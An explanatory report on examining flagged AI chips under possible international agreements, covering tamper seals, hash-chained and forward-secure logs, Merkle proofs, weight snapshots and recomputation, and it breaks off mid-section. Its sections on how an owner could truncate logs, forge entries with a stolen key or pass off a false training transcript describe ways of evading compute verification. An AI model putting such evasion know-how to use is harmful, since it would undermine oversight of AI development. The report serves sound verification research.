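# Forensic examination of flagged AI chips without exposing model secrets

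## What is a flagged AI chip, and which secrets could its examination expose?

A flagged AI chip is an accelerator (a chip built for AI computation, together with the memory packaged beside it) that monitoring under an agreement has identified as possibly tampered with or used against the rules. Forensic examination means finding out afterwards whether it was. No regime for such examinations exists, but there are proposals, laboratory results on parts of the problem, and practice in older fields such as nuclear arms control.

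Suppose two rival states have agreed to declare in advance every AI training run above a set amount of computation. An essay in War on the Rocks, an American magazine on defence and strategy, works through a roughly similar agreement between the United States and China. One state has declared a data centre with several thousand AI chips. For two nights, monitoring equipment shows one chip drawing full power while the owner's log lists it as idle. At the chip's next check-in, its firmware, the low-level software that starts and runs it, matches no declared version. The monitoring system flags the chip. The owner denies wrongdoing and says a technician swapped a faulty board for a spare, updated the firmware and ran a stress test. That may well be true, but an owner who had used the chip for a secret training run would probably say the same.

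The state or company that owns the chip is the inspected party (the "prover" in technical papers). The state or body checking whether the owner kept the rules is the verifying party (the "verifier"). The inspected party cannot simply refuse. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper mostly from the research institute RAND, that states could treat a refusal to cooperate as a sign of a violation, as they do in nuclear non-proliferation. The easiest way for the inspected party to show that it kept the rules is to hand over the chip, but doing so might expose part of its best model.

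One accelerator cannot train a leading model, and the rules that Baker and colleagues have in mind concern thousands of chips running for months. A single flagged chip matters as a sample of the others. An owner who can alter one chip's firmware without being caught can probably do it to thousands, and a chip used in an undeclared run was almost certainly one of many.

A flag also doesn't prove much by itself, because some flags will be false alarms, including every flag in an honest data centre. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a review of twenty proposed mechanisms, cites classifiers that recognise AI training from power, network and chip-usage data with 95% accuracy. At that rate, a monitor that sorted 1,000 jobs would get about 50 wrong, and the figure comes from cooperative settings, where nobody was disguising anything. Ansari found no published false-alarm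 rate for detection from power readings alone.

### What the investigator wants to know

"Was this chip misused?" is really several questions, and the answers can come apart:

- Is this the chip that the owner declared, or another one in its place?
- Did anyone alter it physically?
- Did its firmware change, and to what?
- What did it compute?
- For whom did it compute it?

If the owner's story in the opening case is true, the chip is not the declared one and its firmware did change, but nobody broke the rule on training runs. Conversely, a genuine chip with unchanged firmware can run a forbidden training job, because nothing in ordinary firmware distinguishes it from a permitted one.

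The answers also depend on one another. The chip's records of its own work are only as reliable as the firmware that wrote them, and a check on the firmware is only as reliable as the hardware that performs it. An investigator who examines only the workload may therefore be relying on forged records.

Most of the rules that states might want to verify concern the workload, the computation that the chip ran. According to Baker and colleagues, much of the verification problem, whatever the rule, is identifying which models, data and code the chips used. Unfortunately, that information also includes the secrets. An investigator can identify a chip without learning anything about what it ran, but to determine what it ran, a person or a machine has to examine the records or the memory.

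### Where the evidence sits

The compute die is the silicon that does the arithmetic. On Nvidia's H100, a widely used accelerator, it has 80 billion transistors. Its working values vanish almost as soon as it loses power, but it keeps counts while it runs. Ansari lists counters on the H100 for arithmetic operations, instructions, memory accesses, traffic over the links to other chips and to the host, and power use. In the opening case, a reliable operation count would be very useful, since an idle chip performs next to no operations. But engineers built these counters for debugging and firmware can access them, so Ansari judges them the weakest basis for metering against an adversary. Counters of this kind also generally reset to zero when the chip restarts. The die is also physical evidence, since an added circuit or a probe mark remains on it after the power is off.

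High-bandwidth memory is made of stacked memory chips in the same package as the die. While a model runs, this memory holds its weights, the numbers the model learned in training, so anyone who copies them has the model. When the chip is answering users, the memory also holds a working representation of their conversations. During training, it holds batches of training data and the running statistics used to adjust each weight. The memory loses its contents when the power is cut, though not immediately. It is the richest source of evidence about what the chip computed, and the one the owner has the most reason to protect.

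Firmware storage is usually a small flash memory on the board that keeps its contents without power. It holds the firmware, settings, and often a serial number and a list of faults. An examiner can read out the firmware and compare it with the maker's official release. A match is some evidence against tampering but does not rule it out, because hostile code can also sit in working memory and disappear at the next restart.

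Fuses are microscopic links that the maker, or the chip itself, can blow but never restore, so they hold some of the most durable evidence on the chip. They commonly record the chip's identity, which debugging ports are shut, and the oldest firmware version the chip will accept. They contain no information about workloads.

The device key is a secret key inside the chip, which the chip uses to sign statements about itself. It contains nothing about workloads, but leaking it would do lasting damage because whoever holds the key can make another machine pass for this chip. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) propose an enclosure around the chip and its memory that wipes this key and every other secret inside if anyone interferes with it. The enclosure could optionally also blow a large number of fuses so that the chip never runs again.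 This is called tamper response, as opposed to tamper evidence, where interference only leaves a trace that someone can find later. Tamper response protects the owner's secrets well, but it leaves the investigator with a dead chip that can no longer sign anything. The chip's state suggests interference but does not show who interfered, or whether a technician set off the mechanism by accident.

Two places outside the accelerator matter as much. One is the network card, which connects the server to the rest of the cluster and has its own firmware, addresses and traffic counters. A stress test on one board sends almost nothing to other servers, while a board taking part in a large training run exchanges data with them constantly, so the card's counters could provide strong evidence for or against the owner's account.

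The host server sends work to the accelerator. The server's disks and main memory hold the programs, job schedule, account names, driver logs and often whole copies of weights and data. The accelerator generally has no record of which customer sent the numbers it processes, so examiners need the server to find out who the work was for. However, server logs are ordinary files that an administrator can edit. The server also likely contains a lot of material unrelated to the flag.

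### Whose secrets these are

| Secret | Owner | Where an examiner could meet it | What a rival would gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | The developer of the model | High-bandwidth memory, host disks | The model, or part of it |
| Training data | The developer, and the people and firms whose material it includes | High-bandwidth memory during training, host disks | Costly data, some of it personal |
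| Code and methods | The developer | Host server, high-bandwidth memory | A shorter path to an equally good model |
| User data | Users and their employers | High-bandwidth memory while the model answers, host logs | Private and commercial information |
| Military workloads | The state | High-bandwidth memory, host server, network records | What the armed forces use AI for, and how well it works |
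| Chip design | The chip maker and its suppliers | Compute die, firmware storage | Help in copying the chip or attacking it |

The chip's owner often owns few of these secrets. A cloud company may have bought the accelerator, a developer in another country may be renting it, and the design belongs to a maker who is party to neither contract. The inspected party's consent therefore does not cover everyone whose secrets could be exposed. The chip design is a special case because a weakness found in one chip exists in every other chip of the same type, possibly including those in the verifying party's own data centres.

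How much of a model would one chip give away? Take a model of one trillion weights, stored at one byte each. That makes 1,000 gigabytes (GB), too much for one accelerator, so the operator spreads it evenly over 16:

1,000 GB ÷ 16 = 62.5 GB per chip.

An examiner who copied the flagged chip's memory would have a sixteenth of the model. That fraction could not answer questions on its own, but the examiner could still learn from the sizes and layout of its blocks of numbers a good deal about how the developer built the model. If the operator divided the model by layers, the copy would also contain several complete, working layers.

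Repeated examinations are a larger worry than a single one because they could expose the whole model. Operators of popular models run many copies, each split across its own group of 16 chips. A verifying party that could choose which chips to examine would need only 16 examinations to assemble the whole model. If chips were flagged at random, with each of the 16 positions equally likely, it would take about 54 examinations on average. The parties therefore have to consider what a series of examinations would disclose, as well as what each one would, and whether anyone keeps copies of the extracted data between them.

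An examination can also expose secrets that are not stored in any memory. The essay in War on the Rocks lists what a monitor might learn while checking compliance: how fast a state can mobilise its computing power, where the bottlenecks are, which facilities support national-security work, and how a leading laboratory organises its training. An investigator in the server room would pick up much of this without opening a file. The essay describes the engineering task as "to separate the compliance signal from the secret", and adds that the inspected party should be able to check what the other side collected, kept and passed on. Whether this can work against a state adversary remains "conjecture", according to the essay. It also warns that the inspected party has to consider what a rival could infer from stored data with later AI systems. A copied memory image is about the worst case of this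 risk.

In principle, a trusted third party could examine everything and report only the verdict. Petrie and colleagues start from this idea but think it would be extremely difficult to find or create a body that all major powers would trust with the job.

### Four cryptographic tools

Most proposals for examining a chip without exposing its contents rest on a handful of standard techniques.

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length, such as 256 bits, called the file's hash. The same file always gives the same hash, but changing one letter gives a completely different one. If the hash function is secure, nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same hash or to recover an unknown file from its hash. An examiner can therefore check whether the firmware on a suspect chip matches the declared version by comparing their hashes, without reading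 either.

A commitment uses a hash to fix the content of a record without revealing it. Each night the owner sends the verifying party the hash of that day's log and keeps the log itself. If a chip is flagged months later and the owner has to open the log, only the original file will match the hash. When a record can take only a few values, such as "idle" or "training", a rival can hash every possibility and see which one matches. To prevent this, the owner usually hashes the record *m* together with a long random number *r*, giving the commitment H(*r*, *m*), and reveals *r* only when opening the record. A commitment only prevents later changes, so a log that was false when the owner wrote it will still match its hash.

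A digital signature uses a pair of keys, one secret and one public. The holder of the secret key computes a signature on a message, and anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches that exact message. An attestation is a statement that a chip signs about its identity, its firmware or what it ran. Whoever checks it also needs evidence that the public key belongs to a genuine chip, which the maker normally provides by signing that public key with a key of its own. A valid attestation shows that the chip's secret key signed the statement, but the statement can still be false if a thief has the key or if altered firmware can make the chip sign anything.

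Public-key encryption also uses a pair of keys. Anyone can encrypt a message with the public key, but only the holder of the secret key can decrypt it. A chip that has only the public key can therefore encrypt a record that it cannot decrypt. This allows escrowed records, which are kept encrypted in case of an investigation, with no single party holding the decryption key. One way to arrange this is threshold decryption, which requires a set number of key holders to act together.

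### Why looking afterwards is different

Monitoring covers every declared chip all the time, so it has to be cheap, and each reading has to be nearly harmless to the owner. An examination covers one chip, or a few, after something has looked wrong, so it can take weeks and use instruments that nobody would install in a data centre. But the investigator has only the evidence that remains. Memory has lost power, counters have restarted, and the suspected party held the chip between the event and the examination. An examination therefore depends heavily on the keys the parties installed, the commitments they lodged and the logs they sealed before any flag. If nobody recorded the chip's work at the time, even the most careful laboratory may learn little about it.

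An examination could reveal a great deal about one machine at one moment, whereas monitoring reveals a little about everything, and these small disclosures add up. According to the War on the Rocks essay, a series of bare attestations may reveal the timing of a laboratory's experiments. The verifying party also has a say in when a flag leads to an examination, so the inspected party will suspect that some flags are pretexts.

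Nuclear negotiators faced a similar problem. According to the same essay, in early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year under a comprehensive test ban, and the United States wanted seven. Inspections were needed because seismographs could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, but inspectors could also spy. The essay describes both numbers as political judgements about how much doubt a government would accept, not technical findings. The talks failed to produce a comprehensive ban, and the treaty that the parties signed later that year left out underground tests, which required intrusive verification. An equivalent agreement for AI chips would set how many examinations could take place each year, how deep they could go, and whose word would be enough to trigger one.

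Monitoring is not enough on its own, partly because there are limits to how secure chips can realistically be. Ansari argues that the hardware should aim for tamper evidence, comparable to the verification work of the International Atomic Energy Agency (the UN-linked nuclear inspectorate), and should not promise to be tamper-proof. This seems right, because a state could put a great deal of money and skill into attacking its own chips. But a broken seal is useful only if someone examines it, so a regime built on tamper evidence needs an examination procedure from the start.

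### The position in late 2026

Governments are far from having such a procedure. On 24 September, Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported that China's commerce ministry had announced a first dialogue on AI with the United States, held within the two countries' trade consultations. Two days later, *Urgent* (2026), a bulletin from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, reported that Xi Jinping's visit to Washington had produced a standing dialogue on AI risks and benefits, with a round due in November, and a communication channel for AI incidents. Donald Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November amid new friction over American restrictions on AI chips, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, and they expect to meet in Miami in December.

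Afterwards the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that the two presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* noted that no written statement from the talks included this ("SI", for super intelligence, is the Trump administration's term for AI). TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* observed that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. As the two governments have described them, the dialogue and the incident channel don't involve declaring data centres or inspecting chips. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, told AFP that an arms control treaty for AI was very unlikely for the foreseeable future (The Straits Times, *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*).

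Research is further along than diplomacy, but it is still mostly theoretical. Baker and colleagues believe that states could eventually verify rules on large-scale AI by several independent routes. They also expect that, until research makes substantial progress, owners could get around the technical ones, whether built into chips or attached to them. Many of the devices do not yet exist. Ansari finds that the mechanisms a treaty would need most, such as trustworthy metering on the chip and cryptographic proof of how a developer trained a model, are the least mature. Ansari cites an estimate that metering and other on-chip functions would take 18 months to 4 years to develop, and a further 4 years to reach enough of the chips in use. On 24 November 2026 the Safe AI Forum, which organises exchanges between Chinese and Western AI scientists, published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*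 (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), whose twelve authors include Chinese and Western researchers. They sort the possible approaches into oversight, proof and infrastructure, and conclude that arrangements acceptable to both sides will need further research, testing and engagement with public authorities and industry.

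## What can a sealed tamper log prove about a chip?

A tamper log is a record of events that bear on whether someone interfered with a chip, such as an opened enclosure, a power failure, a firmware change or an odd sensor reading. A small processor next to the accelerator writes the entries. The log is sealed by a physical enclosure, which makes it hard to reach the processor and its sensors without leaving a trace, and by cryptography, which makes it hard to rewrite the entries afterwards. In the opening case, such a log could show whether and when anyone opened the enclosure on the night the technician supposedly swapped the board.

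The parts all exist in other equipment, such as the hardened modules in which banks keep their cryptographic keys, but it is less clear whether they would work on AI chips. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O’Gara, Kulp et al., 2025) notes that much of the research on hardware security concerns low-power devices such as smart cards. AI chips draw hundreds of watts, and engineers have not yet tested the existing protections on them extensively.

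### Seals, meshes and sensors

The simplest protection is a numbered seal over the lid or the screws. An inspector notes the number at installation and later checks that the same seal is still there and undamaged. This works only if nobody can copy the seal, or take it off and put it back. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025), the engineering companion to the enclosure proposal described earlier, mentions that some Cold War seals can apparently be defeated. It argues that seals would still be useful, because defeating them on a large fraction of the chips in a data centre without anyone noticing would be difficult, and most data centres already have cameras. But a broken seal only shows that someone opened the enclosure between two inspections, which may be months apart.

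A conductive mesh can also record when someone tampered with the enclosure. Thin conductors run back and forth through the enclosure wall, and a circuit continuously measures their resistance or capacitance. A drill that cuts or shifts a conductor changes the reading, and the processor logs the time. Other sensors measure temperature, its rate of change, supply voltage, radiation and laser light to detect attacks that leave the wall intact. One experimental design fills the enclosure with radio waves and measures their reflections, which change when an object is pushed inside. According to Petrie and Aarne, tests of the prototype have so far used only metallic probes.

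All of these sensors need power, so O'Gara and colleagues consider batteries and even a continuous power supply during shipment, much as shippers keep some goods refrigerated in transit.

Another kind of enclosure protects its contents even when the power is off. Each mesh has slightly different irregularities from manufacturing, which a circuit measures every time the chip starts and turns into a secret key. Engineers call this a physically unclonable function, or PUF. The chip needs that key to decrypt its device key and other secrets. If someone cuts the mesh while the chip is off, the next measurement produces the wrong key, and the chip can't decrypt them. Petrie and Aarne note that deriving the key may take seconds, whereas active sensors can respond in closer to milliseconds. A good design probably needs both, and O'Gara and colleagues describe one in which the same circuit derives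 the key at start-up and then switches to continuous monitoring.

Opening such an enclosure for an examination destroys the key, just as an attack would. An investigator therefore has to collect any signed statements needed from the chip beforehand.

Heat is one of two practical problems that make AI chips harder to enclose than bank equipment. An Nvidia B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts, so air, liquid or a conducting plate has to carry heat through the enclosure wall, and every opening for this is a possible way in for an attacker.

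The other problem is that repairs give owners legitimate reasons to open enclosures. Petrie and Aarne cite Meta's training of Llama 3 on 16,000 H100 chips, which was interrupted 466 times in 54 days, or more than eight times a day. Confirmed hardware faults caused 78% of the unexpected interruptions. Many of these would not require opening an enclosure, but a cluster of that size would still have frequent legitimate openings, and an owner could hide an illegitimate one among them. Enclosing a whole rack is quicker to engineer than enclosing each chip, but then one repair exposes every chip in the rack.

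### Why erasing keys can erase evidence

Tamper evidence only leaves a trace, while tamper response also erases keys or disables the chip. Which one an agreement needs depends on its purpose. Petrie and Aarne think tamper evidence is enough for checking whether the parties kept the rules, as long as nobody could tamper with many chips unnoticed. If the agreement has to guarantee how the owner will use a chip in future, they want tampering to disable the chip permanently. Tamper response also protects owners, because it stops a thief who opens the enclosure from finding usable keys or weights.

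A tamper response deprives the investigator of evidence. Once the chip has erased its device key, it cannot sign even a final statement about its log. If it encrypted the log with a key it has also erased, nobody can read the log. The contents of working memory are lost too. Some designs go further and destroy the silicon. *Thwarting Key Extraction and Supply Chain attacks by Detonating GPUs*, a 2025 talk at the BSides Las Vegas security conference, argued that destruction protects secrets better than erasure, but acknowledged that it usually makes the remains difficult to analyze.

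A guilty owner could also trigger the tamper response deliberately and blame a faulty sensor. If the agreement treated a wiped chip as no evidence either way, guilty owners would be tempted to wipe their chips to end an investigation. But treating a wiped chip as proof of guilt would punish honest owners for false alarms, which are bound to happen among many thousands of chips.

The processor can reduce the problem by responding to an intrusion in the right order. When a sensor detects one, the processor should first write and sign a log entry, then copy it to storage outside the enclosure, and only then erase the device key. If the processor encrypts its log with somebody else's public key, that person can still read it after the erasure. An attacker may have cut the network cable beforehand, so the entry might not reach remote storage. Petrie and Aarne suggest that each accelerator should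 also send frequent "all OK" signals, and that someone should investigate any chip that misses one. The last signal then gives the earliest possible time of the incident, even if the chip never works again.

### How the log works

Each entry contains a number, the time, a description of the event and the hash of the previous entry. If *i* is the number, *t* the time, *m* the event and *h* the hash, then

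*h*ᵢ = H(*i*, *t*ᵢ, *m*ᵢ, *h*ᵢ₋₁).

The device key signs *h*ᵢ. The number comes from a counter in protected memory that can only go up. At agreed times, the owner gives the latest hash to the verifying party or to anyone else outside the owner's control. Because every hash depends on the one before, that hash fixes the whole log up to that point.

Lodging a hash takes very little communication. Schneier and Kelsey calculate in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* that the commitment which opens a log could be shortened to about 22 digits, which someone could read out over the telephone. A military data centre with no outside network connection could therefore still take part.

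Here is a log of four entries, with invented hashes shortened to four characters. A battery keeps the sensors running while the main power is off.

| Entry | Time | Event | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20:00 | Self-test passed | 0000 | 7c1e |
| 2 | 22:04 | Main power lost | 7c1e | a94b |
| 3 | 22:31 | Enclosure opened | a94b | 3d07 |
| 4 | 23:50 | Main power restored | 3d07 | f562 |

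At midnight the owner gives the verifying party f562, the hash of entry 4. The next morning the owner changes entry 3 to "Self-test passed". The altered entry has a different hash, say e81a, but entry 4 still contains the old one, 3d07, so the chain breaks. The owner can repair the break by writing e81a into entry 4, but this changes the hash of entry 4 to, say, 19cc, which doesn't match the f562 held by the verifying party. The signatures fail as well, because the device key signed the old hashes and the owner cannot make it sign the new ones. Deleting entry 3 would make the entry numbers jump from 2 to 4.

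Removing entries from the end of a log is harder to detect. Suppose a second chip's log records a self-test, a loss of power, a return of power and then, as entry 4, "Enclosure opened". The owner deletes entry 4 and hands over the first three. The shortened log contains no errors, since each entry has the correct previous hash and a genuine signature, and the numbers run 1, 2, 3.

The verifying party cannot detect the cut from the log alone. If it holds the hash of entry 4, the shortened log will not match, but if the last hash it received was that of entry 2, the shortened log is consistent with everything it knows. If hashes are deposited once a day at midnight, the owner has up to 24 hours to delete recent entries. More frequent deposits shorten this period.

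The chip's own counter can also reveal a deletion, since it will read 4 while the log ends at 3, provided that the chip still works and the examiner can trust it. Compulsory entries can help too. If the chip has to write one every ten minutes, a log that ends at 22:10 is suspicious at 22:20. Schneier and Kelsey stress that cryptographic methods can only make deletion detectable, not prevent it, and that detection requires the logging machine to eventually communicate with a trusted one.

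### When someone steals the key

Anyone who extracts the device key can sign false entries. This is a realistic worry, because researchers reported in 2025 that they had extracted attestation keys from commercial processors. If the key never changes, the thief can also replace the entry about the break-in with a harmless one and sign it. The lodged hashes protect only the entries that the chip wrote before the last deposit, and the entry about the break-in will often be newer.

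Forward security is the property that old entries stay protected after a later theft of the key. Schneier and Kelsey, who also published their method in a journal as *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics* (1999), achieve it by changing the key after every entry. The machine starts with a secret key *A*₀. It uses the current key to compute a message authentication code for each entry, a short tag that only someone with that key can produce. Then it hashes the key to get the next one,

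*A*ⱼ₊₁ = H(*A*ⱼ),

and irretrievably erases the old one. A thief who breaks in after entry 4 finds *A*₅ and can compute *A*₆, *A*₇ and so on. To get *A*₄ the thief would have to run the hash function backwards, which nobody knows how to do. Bellare and Yee (2001), in a paper whose first version dates from 1998, developed forward-secure authentication more generally and also applied it to keeping access logs safe through break-ins.

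Suppose the second chip wrote "Enclosure opened" as entry 4 and moved its key forward before the thief could read it. The thief can delete entry 4 but cannot write a harmless replacement, because that requires the key *A*₄. Continuing from entry 5 would leave a visible gap, and ending the log at entry 3 would leave no record of anything later, so the thief cannot produce a clean log that runs to the present day.

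This depends on whether the enclosure's sensor detects the intrusion, and the processor finishes its log entry and erases the old key, before the attacker takes control. Schneier and Kelsey note that if the attacker takes control before the machine has replaced the key, the latest entry is unprotected. If no sensor detects the intrusion, the log will have no entry for it.

Schneier and Kelsey designed their method to protect logs from untrustworthy owners as well as outside attackers. One of their examples is a computer whose marginally trusted operator wants to rewrite its history. But the method protects only the entries the machine wrote before an attacker took control of it.

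Under an AI agreement, the suspect has the machine from the first day, so the method relies on the enclosure to keep the logging processor out of the suspect's control until someone breaches the enclosure. Log entries from before the breach keep their value, but later ones have none because the attacker controls what the processor writes.

The starting key, *A*₀, is a harder problem. The trusted machine in Schneier and Kelsey's scheme needs it to check the tags, but anyone who has it can compute every later key and forge the whole log. That is acceptable when a bank owns the trusted machine and the logging machine is a customer's electronic wallet, but a state is unlikely to give a rival the means to fabricate a record of tampering. *Logcrypt* (Holt and Seamons, 2005) solves this with public-key signatures, which let the verifying party check entries without being able to create them.

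Schneier and Kelsey also suggest that logging machines should regularly record each other's latest hashes. To rewrite one chip's log, an owner would then also have to rewrite the logs of the machines that had recorded its hashes. This would help most if some of those machines were in somebody else's data centre.

### Showing one entry and hiding the rest

A chip that writes an entry every ten seconds produces 8,640 a day and about 3.15 million a year. An investigator may need only one night's entries, but connecting an early entry to the latest hash in a plain chain requires a link for every entry in between. At 32 bytes a link, a year of links could come to about 100 megabytes per chip.

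A Merkle tree does the same job with far less data. The computer scientists Scott Crosby and Dan Wallach proposed a version for tamper-evident logs in 2009. The logger hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs, then hashes those results in pairs, until only one hash is left, which is the root. For four entries,

root = H(H(*h*₁, *h*₂), H(*h*₃, *h*₄)),

where each *h* is here the hash of one entry alone. The owner lodges the root. To prove later that entry 3 belongs to the log, the owner shows entry 3 together with *h*₄ and H(*h*₁, *h*₂). The verifying party computes *h*₃ from the entry, combines it with the other two values and checks that the result equals the root. Entries 1, 2 and 4 stay closed. As with any commitment, each entry needs a random number in it to prevent guessing.

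Doubling the length of the log adds only one hash to the proof. A log of 3.15 million entries needs a proof of 22 hashes, or 704 bytes. A similar short proof shows that today's tree still contains yesterday's entries unchanged, so the verifying party can confirm without receiving the log that the owner has only added to it.

Proving that the log doesn't contain something is harder. The owner can show that entry 3 is there, but showing that no entry from March records an opening would mean revealing every entry from March. A simple fix would be for the chip to include a running total of openings in each entry. If the total was 2 in the last entry of February and still 2 in the last entry of March, the owner needs to reveal only those two entries.

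### What the log gives away

A tamper log contains no weights, data or code, but it can still reveal something about the owner's work.

| Entries | Use to the investigator | What a rival could infer |
|---|---|---|
| Times of starting and stopping | Unexplained use | When large jobs begin and how long they last |
| Power | Unexplained use | How busy the chip is, and perhaps with what kind of work |
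| Temperature | Signs of interference with the chip or its sensors | Much the same as from power, with a delay |
| Openings and repairs | Comparison with the owner's maintenance records | Failure rates, stocks of spares, how quickly staff restore a system |
| Firmware changes | Undeclared versions | Which known weaknesses the owner has not yet fixed |

Power readings are probably the most revealing. Petrie and Aarne list them among the data that could identify types of workload, and they would be as useful to a spy as to an inspector. But Ansari notes that power alone cannot distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation.

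Comparing many logs would reveal more than reading one. If power rises on 4,000 chips in the same second and falls on all of them three weeks later, those chips were almost certainly working on one job. A rival would then know the job's size and duration. For a military data centre, the repair records could be just as sensitive, because they indicate how much of the system is working and how long it would take to recover from damage.

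The owner can limit this by logging less. An entry could record only that the temperature left its permitted range, not the temperature itself. Schneier and Kelsey's scheme also lets the owner reveal only some types of entry. It derives each entry's encryption key partly from the entry's type, so a reader who receives the keys for "Enclosure opened" cannot use them to decrypt power readings. Petrie and Aarne suggest leaving workload logs on site, unread until an incident makes them necessary, or releasing them after a delay. A tamper log could be handled the same way.

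But some of the detail the owner would like to leave out is useful evidence. In the opening case, the chip is under suspicion because it drew full power on two nights. A log that recorded only openings might confirm that a technician swapped the board, but detailed power readings would show whether the chip then ran for an hour, as it might in a stress test, or until morning. Keeping the detailed readings encrypted on site and decrypting only those from the two nights seems the better compromise.

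### How much an intact log is worth

A complete log with valid signatures and no record of an opening shows that the sensors reported none. How well this rules out an undetected opening depends on the enclosure. Based on the public literature, Petrie and Aarne think that the best enclosures are very difficult to circumvent, but that states can probably compromise them. They could not estimate what each additional chip would cost an attacker.

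The main public benchmark is FIPS 140, an American government standard for equipment that stores and uses cryptographic keys. Broadly, its highest level, level 4, requires an enclosure that detects penetration from any direction and erases the secrets inside, along with protection against abnormal voltages and temperatures. Petrie and Aarne counted four devices on sale with this rating, from IBM and a company called Private Machines. Nobody has publicly broken them, although researchers extracted a key from an older IBM device. The makers publish little about how their protections work, so outsiders can't easily judge them. A certificate shows that a design passed a set of laboratory tests, not that it would withstand an intelligence service with many copies to practise on. These devices are also much smaller and cooler than an AI accelerator.

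Petrie and Aarne warn that states subject to verification may help design and manufacture the enclosure, and could give it a subtle weakness that only they know about.

Petrie and Aarne's main answer to these doubts is that a state that wanted to cheat on a large training run would have to alter thousands of chips. If each covert opening had a 1% chance of leaving a trace, the chance that 1,000 openings left none would be 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000. For a single flagged chip, the same enclosure would miss the opening 99 times in 100. The calculation also assumes that the openings are independent, but an attacker who has found a method that the sensors cannot detect may be able to repeat it on every chip of the same design. Clean logs from a whole data centre are therefore good evidence against improvised tampering, but much weaker evidence against tampering by a state that has perfected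 its method in advance.

Someone who steals a chip's device key can give false log entries valid signatures. If nobody knows when the theft took place, the investigator can rely only on entries that match hashes lodged before the earliest date it could plausibly have happened. Later entries might be true, but their signatures no longer help to show that.

A tamper log is usually better evidence that an enclosure was opened than that it stayed closed. An authentic entry reading "Enclosure opened, 22:31" means that a sensor registered something at that time, though it may have been a fault. The entry doesn't show who was there or why. In the report's opening case, a technician opens the enclosure in both the innocent and the guilty version of events, so the investigator would compare the entry with camera footage, work orders and the spare board's log, which should show that its enclosure was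 undisturbed until that night.

Some violations don't disturb the enclosure. For example, a forbidden training job on an unaltered chip would leave nothing in the tamper log except perhaps a long period of high power. Detecting it requires records of the jobs themselves, like those Kalayappan and Sarangi proposed in *SecX*, a design for a recorder built into the chip. The log also can't reveal changes that someone made before the enclosure was in place, which an examiner could find only by imaging the circuits.

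## How can a chip's past workloads be checked without handing over the records?

A record of a chip's jobs contains most of what the owner wants to protect. Several proposals therefore have the owner keep the records on its own site and give the verifying party only commitments to them. If monitoring flags a chip months later, the owner has to feed the original records into a machine that both sides accept. The machine checks the records against the commitments and releases only an answer in an agreed form.

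Like the tamper log, a commitment doesn't help if the record was false from the start. The verifying party therefore needs hashes that don't depend on the owner's honesty, and a way to test whether the records are true. The usual test is recomputation, which means rerunning some of the recorded work and comparing the results.

### Snapshots of the weights

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) describes a version of this for training runs. At random moments, the chip's firmware briefly freezes the chip and copies the part of its memory that holds weights to the owner's storage. The firmware also hashes the copy, and either keeps the hash in memory that only the firmware can write to, or signs it and sends it to a server that the verifying party trusts. The timing must be random because an owner who knew when the next snapshot was due could load harmless weights just beforehand.

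The weights make a good fingerprint because the training code, settings, random starting values and order of the data determine them almost exactly. One chip's share contains millions or billions of numbers, so a different training run would practically never produce the same ones by accident. Shavit proposes that the owner keep a transcript of every run, containing the settings, the data in order, and full copies of the weights saved at regular intervals (checkpoints). If an inspector later found a snapshot hash on a chip, the owner would have to supply the snapshot and a transcript of the training that produced it.

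Repeating a whole training run would cost as much as the original, so the check covers only some segments. Suppose a run lasted 100,000 steps and the owner saved a checkpoint every 1,000. Repeating five of the 100 segments takes about 5% of the original computation. For each one, the checking machine loads the checkpoint *W*ᵢ, trains for *k* steps on the recorded data, and accepts the segment if its result *W′*ᵢ₊ₖ is close enough to the owner's next checkpoint:

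‖*W*ᵢ₊ₖ − *W′*ᵢ₊ₖ‖ < ε.

The checking happens in a cluster that both parties trust or jointly oversee, with no outside connection and no permanent storage. The verifying party supplies the hashes, the owner supplies the originals, and the cluster outputs "passed" or "failed". The cluster can then check the transcript against the agreement's rules, for instance by adding up the computation or testing the finished model.

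A dishonest owner would try to invent an innocent transcript that ends at the same snapshot. The crudest way is to claim that the snapshot shows the random starting values from before training. Shavit would block this by making owners generate these values from a short number using a known method, so that anyone can reproduce them. The firmware could also log a hash of the data and settings before training begins, when nobody can know what the weights will be at the snapshot. It is not obvious how to do that for reinforcement learning, where the training data may not exist in advance. Researchers have defeated earlier checks of this type, and Shavit leaves a provably secure version as an open problem.

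The method works better for large training runs than for single chips. In Shavit's worked example, each chip takes one snapshot every ten days on average. A chip that trains for 30 days has a 95% chance (1 − exp(−3)) of holding at least one snapshot of the run. If someone misuses a chip for two days, the chance is about 18% (1 − exp(−0.2)). But 4,000 chips training for those two days would together take about 800 snapshots.

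### The black box

Petrie and Aarne build on Shavit's method in their proposal for flexHEG, the hardened enclosure described earlier. Besides the snapshot hashes, their log could contain the kernels the chip ran (small programs that tell it what to calculate) and its pattern of communication with other chips. They compare a log that stays on site, unread until an incident, to an aircraft's black box.

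Nobody would then read the records of a chip that never came under suspicion. But once the black box is opened, the simplest audit exposes a great deal, because the owner has to show full memory snapshots and the code and data that explain them. Petrie and Aarne add that such audits could take skilled engineers a lot of time. They also suggest that a language model running on the owner's site could read the logs instead of a human auditor. As the software improved, it could recheck old logs, so an owner who cheated today would also have to fool later versions.

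### Hashing the traffic instead

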